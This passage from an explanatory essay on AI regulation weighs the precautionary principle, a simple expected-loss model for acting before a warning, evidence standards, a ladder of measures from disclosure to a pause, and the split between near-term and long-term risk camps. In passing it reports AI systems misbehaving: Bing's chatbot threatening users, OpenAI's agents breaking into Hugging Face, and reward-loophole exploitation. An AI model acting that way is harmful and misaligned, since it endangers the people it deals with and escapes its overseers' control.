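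Followed everywhere, the rule would be absurdly timid. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator who looked only at worst cases would ban it. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he thinks it attractive in some circumstances. Gardiner, building on the work of John Rawls, would use it only when four conditions hold:

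- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The riskier option could end in something unacceptable.
- The threat is credible.

Extinction meets the third condition. Sceptics such as Kaplan deny that the threat is credible, and it is also disputed whether anyone can put a useful probability on it. The second condition is the hardest for supporters of strict AI rules to meet. People care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, and Sunstein expects that eliminating every worst case would mean giving up extraordinary gains. A rule that required giving up almost nothing would easily meet the condition, but hardly anyone would need a principle to justify it.

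Sunstein (2006) proposes a less demanding rule for disasters in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People often fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty* after Frank Knight, so regulators cannot do the usual calculation.

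He would still have regulators roughly compare costs and benefits by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He concludes in a 2024 essay that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he names AI as a possible example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He takes this position despite criticizing the strong principle, but it supports early AI rules only if waiting really is imprudent.

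### Acting early or waiting for a warning

If governments wait to regulate AI, research may make unknown dangers measurable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, describes an *evidence dilemma*: a government can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier edition on the risks of each choice. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI abilities improved in a sudden leap.

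David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change its course easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He pointed out that an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the internet, whose early technical choices have persisted even as their risks became clear.

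Collingridge's example also counts against early rules. A legislature that had acted on the commission's concern would have controlled dust but done nothing about exhaust fumes or the way cars reshaped cities. He therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct later, advice that applies to laws as much as to machines.

A simple model shows when it pays to act before a warning. The numbers are illustrative, and are not estimates of the real danger. Let:

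- *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody acts;
- *q* be the chance that, if a disaster is coming, a clear warning arrives in time to act;
- *r* be the share of the risk that a rule removes;
- *L* be the loss if disaster happens;
- *c* be the cost of acting early.

If a legislature acts early, it pays *c* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the rule removes only part of the risk. If it waits, it will get a warning with probability *q* and can then adopt the same rule. Its expected loss is *p*(1 − *qr*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that early action pays if

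*p*(1 − *q*)*rL* > *c*.

The left side is the expected loss the rule would prevent in cases where no warning comes. It excludes cases with a warning because the legislature ends up with the same protection either way.

Suppose *p* is 0.02, *r* is 0.3, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 1. Someone who accepts these figures thinks disaster is very unlikely and the rule would leave most of the risk in place. If the chance of a warning, *q*, is 0.5, the left side is 3, so acting early is worth three times its cost. If *q* is 0.9, the left side is only 0.6, so waiting is better. The two options are equally good when *q* is about 0.83.

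Two people can therefore agree that the chance of disaster is 2 per cent and still disagree about the law, because they differ on how likely a warning is. Much of the dispute between sceptics and supporters of precaution is about this. Richards and colleagues argue that people would see the danger growing at each stage and stop it, which implies that *q* is high. Swoboda and colleagues give a reason to think it is lower when they point out that new models often have abilities nobody predicted. The warning in the model has to be clear enough to persuade a legislature, and how far recent tests and incidents count as warnings is a separate question. People disagreed, for example, about whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first sign of something much worse or a result of careless engineering.

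The chance of disaster, *p*, still matters. If *p* is 0.1, early action is worthwhile unless *q*, the chance of a warning, is above about 0.97. If *p* is 0.01, that threshold falls to about 0.67. If *p* is below about 0.0033, a rule with this cost and effect is never worthwhile, even if no warning would ever come. A sceptic who is confident that the danger is that small can reject the rule without making any claim about warnings.

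The model's most important assumption is that action after a warning works as well as early action. Collingridge would doubt this, and industries are often hard to regulate once they have become rich. If late action works only half as well, early action saves an expected 3.3 for a cost of 1 even with a 0.9 chance of a warning, and the conclusion reverses. But a rule written after a warning might instead work better than an early one, because legislators would know what they were trying to prevent.

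The model also leaves out false alarms, the small cost of adopting the rule later, and the possibility that an early rule increases the risk, for instance by moving AI development to a country with less careful companies. It treats *r* and *c* as known, although both are guesses. It also assumes the rule has no effect on *q*, but some rules are useful mainly because they make a warning more likely. A reporting requirement that raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce the expected loss by 2.4 in this example, even if it prevented no harm directly, because legislators would more often learn of the danger in time.

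### How much evidence a rule needs

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a large stake in AI, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until researchers understood the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older computer systems. Such demands are hard to argue against because nobody wants policy without evidence.

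Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler biases are harder to find, and many effects on society don't show up in a laboratory.

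Disasters without precedent are the hardest to assess. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. The record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on every launch would still complete nine flights about 39 per cent of the time. Similarly, that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe is weak evidence of what a much more capable one would do.

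They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which insisted for decades that the science was unsettled. They print unlabelled quotations from a doctor who testified on tobacco in 1965, a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990 and members of Congress who opposed the California bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages do sound alike, but so would calls for more evidence about a danger that turned out to be imaginary. By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and oil, but say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

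One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that its proposals were too vague to act on and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to AI businesses. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

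The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce the missing information.

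By 2025 Bommasani was making a similar case. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* that year, he and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that evidence should inform policy, which should in turn help produce evidence faster. The California report, which Newsom had requested after his veto, recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm, although it takes no position on any particular bill. It also recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, as Casado had. But Bommasani and colleagues treat uncertainty about marginal risk as a reason to require more information, rather than a reason to wait, as Casado does.

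They also reject the idea that only past harm counts as evidence. Governments can learn from simulations, from deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and from the history of other industries. They point out that people could predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do before one had ever exploded. But that prediction rested on a well-tested physical theory. No comparable theory predicts what a future AI system will do, so simulations and historical comparisons can justify only weaker conclusions.

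Lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to oppose rules that produce evidence, though it is still a reasonable one to oppose measures that would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

### From disclosure to a pause

Supporters of precaution propose rules that vary greatly in cost and in how easy they would be to undo if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The table lists the main measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

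| Measure | What a developer has to do | Main cost | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and basic facts about its models | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Very easily |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority about serious failures | Staff time and embarrassment | Very easily |
| Outside testing | Let independent experts examine a model | Fees, some delay and a risk of leaks | Easily |
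| Duties triggered by a capability | Add safeguards once tests reveal a specified dangerous ability | Delay and restrictions for the most capable models | Fairly easily |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Delay for everyone and a barrier to new companies | With difficulty, once an agency and licensed companies depend on it |
| Pause | Stop developing more capable models | Lost or late benefits, and ground lost to rivals who carry on | The law can end at once, but nobody can recover the lost time |

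Besides informing the public, disclosure rules that require companies to keep records let courts and regulators compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. Without such a requirement, companies have a reason not to write down what worries their staff. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help an opponent in court. The requirement is unlikely to overburden large developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to assessing the risks of their models.

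Casper and colleagues also answer the worry that such rules start a slippery slope. Information from a reporting system might well lead to stricter laws later, they argue, but only if it persuaded legislators that those laws were needed. This is a good answer if legislators respond to evidence, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects them to respond to news coverage.

Starting with the cheap measures also makes it easier to add stricter ones later. Sunstein (2006) recommends in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators facing a possibly irreversible harm buy an "option", meaning that they spend something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A government with a register of frontier models and a staff of competent testers could impose stricter duties much faster than one starting from nothing. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) point out in *The False Choice in the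 Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers can deal with new threats by amending an existing law. In the model, a standing system makes action after a warning more effective, which reduces the pressure to adopt expensive rules now.

Rules can apply the same idea to individual models by imposing duties when a model reaches a certain capability. Such a rule might require extra security once a model could help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. Companies have already set their own thresholds of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that they were necessary. These rules place little burden on a developer if the dangerous ability never appears. But somebody has to test for the ability reliably, and a company that sets its own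 threshold can also change it.

The proposals of 2026 fall at different points on this scale. The voluntary controls and audits that leading AI companies accepted in the autumn resemble outside testing without legal force. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company are a thorough form of outside testing. A coordinated slowdown is much closer to a pause, and companies may need a government's help to arrange one, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

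After Coxon's resignation, Bernie Sanders announced one of the most restrictive precautionary proposals, a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The pause would affect companies and their customers immediately. Banning superintelligence would take away nothing that exists today, but lawmakers would have to define something nobody has built.

The worked example suggests why such a bill needs a stronger argument than a reporting rule does. Suppose a pause cost 20 instead of 1 and removed the whole risk for good. This is a generous assumption, because most proposals are for a temporary halt. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster and an even chance of a warning, the expected saving would be 10, so the pause would not be worth it. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the expected saving would be 50, so the pause would be worth it. Someone who puts the chance that high, as Evan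 Hubinger does, can consistently want far more drastic measures than someone who thinks disaster very unlikely. The argument for acting despite doubt best supports the cheaper measures.

### Objections to precaution

Sunstein's best-known objection is that precaution also counts against regulation. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A strict AI law, for example, might delay a cancer treatment that would have saved lives. In a 2024 essay, Sunstein adds that regulators should consider best cases as carefully as worst cases, because a new technology may bring what he calls miracles. He notes that some earlier warnings about genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date.

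Defenders reply that he has chosen an unusually extreme principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A delayed treatment can still save later patients, but nobody can recover from extinction. This answer works well for mandatory incident reporting, which would delay very little. It is weaker for a long pause, because everyone who died waiting for a treatment would also be an irreversible loss, and AI might help prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic.

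If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify almost any precaution. Suppose the chance of disaster in the worked example is only one in 100,000, but the loss is a million instead of 1,000. With an even chance of a warning, early action would save an expected 1.5 at a cost of 1. A campaigner could justify any rule this way, even one to guard against an alien invasion, by assuming a bigger loss.

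Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible is meant to prevent this. The philosopher David Resnik similarly asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, for instance because it resembles something that has already happened or fits what researchers know. A detailed account of how an AI system could cause a disaster, rather than the bare possibility of one, would help to meet that standard. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability, which was supposed to be impossible.

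Limited budgets are a more practical constraint on precaution. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many other serious dangers, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it spent all it could on eliminating even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the almost certain dangers. Supporters of AI rules therefore have to show that AI deserves attention ahead of other threats, and that a particular rule would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. Many people who fear AI would accept this requirement because they think the chance of disaster is substantial.

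Rules can also entrench large companies. A safety report may cost about the same to write for a company with 50 employees as for one with 50,000, so the expense is a greater burden on the small company. Privacy law provides some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the European Union began enforcing its data protection rules in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated. Both changes had mostly faded overall by the end of that year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

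The usual reply is to exempt small developers with a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but they think the worst result of a badly placed threshold for a registration requirement is some unnecessary paperwork. That is reasonable for the cheap measures but not for licensing, where a mistake could keep a competitor out of the market altogether. The largest companies' voluntary commitments don't answer the concern about competition, because they suggest that those companies can afford the rules, which is what their smaller rivals are worried about.

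The objection that has influenced American policy most is that if the United States slows down, China will build the most powerful systems first and the world will be no safer. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that this argument depends on three false promises: that a technological lead will last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that winning the race makes a country more secure. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a lead that can disappear that quickly. He adds that without rules, dangerous abilities would spread to hostile states and criminals sooner.

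His figures on the shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion. If Chinese companies are only months behind, a pause in the United States alone would soon put them ahead and would remove little of the total risk. Abiri's claim that rules often help innovation is also weaker than he suggests. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental standards, and one review he cites concludes that these standards generally have small effects on competitiveness. That suggests moderate regulation would do AI companies little harm, but it doesn't show what halting development would do.

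How much a country risks by acting alone depends on the measure. Requiring American companies to report serious incidents would barely slow them, and the government would learn about dangers that Chinese developers may soon face too. For a pause, other countries would need to join, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

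## The case against dividing near-term from long-term risk

Several writers think it is a mistake to divide AI risks into near-term and long-term, as campaigners against present harms and people who fear extinction often do. In their view, the division hides what people disagree about and makes it harder to pass laws that both groups want.

### How the two camps formed

The dispute predates the pause letter. After Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Bill Gates and Elon Musk took up its warning. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that many people in AI reacted badly, since existing systems were far from superintelligence but already caused problems. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions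 Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists".

AI safety and AI ethics also came from different disciplines. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its researchers tend to ask whom a system harms and who should answer for it. They accuse safety researchers of distracting people from those questions. Some engineers complain that "justice" is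 too vague a goal to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5 per cent of these matched keywords from both fields. Among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same field. If the two fields were roughly equal in size and researchers chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half.

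The gap is real, but that percentage exaggerates it. Under the paper's classification, 51 per cent of the 4,564 researchers were "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields. The separate percentages for safety and ethics researchers fit the overall 83.1 per cent exactly if the calculation used only two groups, which suggests that it left out the mixed researchers or assigned each to one side.

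Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of researchers lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of that concentration must therefore come from the way AI researchers collaborate in general. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

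The study leaves out journals, company reports and preprints, and people who never write together may still read each other's work. It also doesn't compare the two groups with other neighbouring specialisms, which may be just as separate.

### Four meanings of near and long

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives each camp a reason to follow the other's work. Policies and research habits adopted now could greatly affect how later dangers turn out, so anyone worried about those dangers should care about present decisions. People who work on privacy or bias could learn from the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

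Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once. One guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

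- *Capability*: whether the problem comes from current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impact*: whether society feels the effects soon or far in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate about it.
- *Extremity*: how large the harm could be.

Confusing these dimensions leads people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon as evidence against Bostrom's warning. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem.

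The table applies the four dimensions to three kinds of case.

| Case | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot implicated in a suicide | Current, and not necessarily a frontier model | Immediate | The death is certain, but the chatbot's part in it is disputed | One life in each case, though many vulnerable people use chatbots |
| An AI agent breaking into a company | Current frontier models | Immediate | The break-in at Hugging Face is certain, but what it implies about later systems is disputed | Limited so far, but potentially very large if an agent attacked a power grid |
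| AI help with a pathogen | Current models or somewhat better ones | In the future, but possibly soon | Low, because nobody can put a precise probability on an attack | Potentially millions of deaths |

Only the chatbot case comes close to what people usually mean by a near-term problem, and even there the cause of the harm is uncertain. The break-in has already happened, but many people fear it mainly as a sign of what more capable agents might do. People often class pathogens as a long-term risk because an attack would be extreme and is hard to predict, but a terrorist would not need a superintelligence and might not wait decades. A legislator who postponed the problem because it was labelled long-term could therefore act far too late.

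The dimensions also cover current AI with very long-lasting effects, which the usual labels leave out. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that today's algorithms could entrench inequality in ways that are hard to reverse, or permanently change what people expect to keep private. Both work on such problems, so they have some interest in calling them neglected.

People would still disagree if the terms were clearer, because the most extreme harms are often the least certain and people have to decide how much weight to give extremity and certainty. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. Someone who cares most about extremity would reply that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a danger to everyone. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the division. They add that people differ over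 values, such as whether to help the worst off first.

### How much of the disagreement is about values

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), a revised version of a December 2025 paper, Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to separate disputes over values from disputes over what will happen. They used AI models to analyse almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's argument about AI into premises, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker had left unsaid.

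The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the basic disagreements behind any others. They compared 9,182 pairs on existential risk and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them. On average, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements in these pairs were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11 per cent about values.

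Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, believes that nobody can permanently control a superintelligence. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The debate about jobs depended even more on forecasts, which made up 48 per cent of basic disagreements. On AI and human relationships, only 26 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other. Values and definitions seemed to matter more on that topic, such as whether an artificial companion can provide real human connection. The sample was too small to be sure of this.

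Two people checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. This suggests the models extracted the arguments well, but the check did not test how they compared them. The guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of everyone with a view on AI. But Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project in which opposing experts debated for months also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect.

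A more important limitation is that the study compared optimists with pessimists, rather than people who put present harms first with people who put extinction first. Two guests could both be pessimists, one about jobs and the other about superintelligence, and disagree about which law to pass first, but the study would not have counted that as a disagreement. Better evidence could therefore narrow the dispute over how likely extinction is without settling how much priority to give people whom AI is harming now.

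### Whether present harms could add up to collapse

In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his fears from Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the two are connected because some present harms could together cause an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture *decisive* risk: a sudden, enormous event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In *accumulative* risk, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little but the total does great damage.

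Her main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers can break in through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too distracted and mistrusted to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

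One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, since societies survived it and most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that governments should monitor for signs that society is nearing a dangerous threshold. But she leaves open where the thresholds are, so a regulator could not yet tell whether society was close to one.

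The idea brings the camps somewhat closer. It gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation, and it encourages regulators to ask what would happen if several systems failed together. But it covers only some present harms, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. A wrongful arrest or a biased hiring decision does little to bring about the collapse in her scenario, which begins with the kind of cyberattack that safety researchers already fear. Campaigners for Robert Williams or the Dutch families do not need a theory of collapse to explain why those people deserved better. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence will take over can just as easily doubt this long sequence of disasters.

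Much of the dispute over priorities also remains. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of advanced AI development to address decisive risk, and a network of regulators in different sectors to address accumulative risk. She wants both, but a government would still have to divide its money between them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term more modestly, for harms that build up through repeated everyday use of AI. It argues that these harms deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do. In this sense, accumulative risk is another concern that needs public attention alongside existential risk, rather than a way to unite the two.

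### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People may not need a shared theory of AI risk to support the same laws. Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms share two causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They cite software meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would be a far more dangerous failure of the same general kind. The other cause is competition, which pushes companies to release products before checking them properly.

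This explanation fits some harms better than others. When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake, the software does what its user wants. Making AI more obedient would not help the victim, nor would it stop a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen.

The practical argument is stronger, because one rule can reduce several risks even if they have different causes. Tokson and colleagues point to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This can show whether the model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and whether it reveals dangerous information. Liability for harm would also address both near-term and long-term risks. Brauner and Chan also propose independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could be used to look for signs that a system can evade human control. They want human oversight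 of critical decisions and more public money for research outside the industry.

Tokson and colleagues also see a political advantage, because fear of catastrophe can win support for regulation from people who take little interest in privacy or discrimination. They think the hard part is getting AI regulation onto the political agenda, and that infighting makes that more difficult.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this kind of cooperation an *incompletely theorized agreement*, a term from constitutional law. People support the same measure for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved, as the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon and a practical problem is urgent.

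They suggest it might work in four areas: research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let governments or companies monitor and influence people. A civil liberties campaigner might support a bill restricting surveillance to protect people today, while someone worried about the distant future might support the same bill for fear that a regime could use surveillance to impose its values forever. In a small example of such agreement, DAIR supported the pause letter's call for watermarks.

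Stix and Maas also use historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have missed a chance to influence policy. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate their argument, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign a treaty.

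They acknowledge that an agreement may fall apart when AI changes, because its supporters never worked out how far it extended. It may also end a debate that would have led to a better policy. The worst result would be a vague, unenforceable principle that everyone can endorse, such as "responsible AI". To avoid this, they recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certificate that a product can earn only by passing named safety tests.

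### Where the aims conflict

Some measures help one cause but harm another. Open models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify, are the clearest example. Outside researchers can examine them for bias, and small companies and public bodies can use them without depending on a few large suppliers. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and a criminal may be able to remove its safeguards. Tokson and colleagues see a benefit in the possibility that regulation might deter open-source development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on who may have powerful AI, would see that as a drawback.

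The two sides want opposite things from the law, so they could not settle the dispute over open models by setting aside their reasons and agreeing on a policy. A legislature could restrict only models with a specified dangerous ability, which would leave most open models unrestricted. But it would still have to decide how much danger justified a restriction, and the two sides would probably disagree.

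Publishing test results can create a similar conflict. Job applicants and their lawyers benefit if an auditor reveals exactly how hiring software fails. Publishing the same detail about a model that helped people make a pathogen might give an attacker useful instructions. A law could require full publication for the hiring software and confidential reports for the pathogen tests, but then a single disclosure rule would not cover both.

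Regulators also have limited staff. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one category of risk will hinder work on others. Their argument is more convincing about winning political support than about running an agency. Testing models for pathogen risks and auditing hiring software may require different specialists, but both jobs need people who understand machine learning and could earn far more at an AI company. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Separate budgets could stop one kind of work from crowding out the other, but legislators would have to decide the size of each.

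## Whether extinction warnings displace present harms or serve AI companies

The *distraction argument* is that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Six days after Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that offering people a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

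Critics claim that warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms, draw money and researchers away from work on those harms, and shift legislation towards dangers nobody has seen. They often add that AI companies issue the warnings because the companies profit from them. The claims about distraction and motive need separate evidence, because companies could issue warnings for profit without distracting anybody, and a sincere warning could still draw attention away from present harms.

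### What people worry about after reading a warning

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

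In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate effects on society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third they asked all three questions.

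The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen too. The table shows Hoes and Gilardi's estimates of how the extinction headlines changed those ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted values allow for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

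| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
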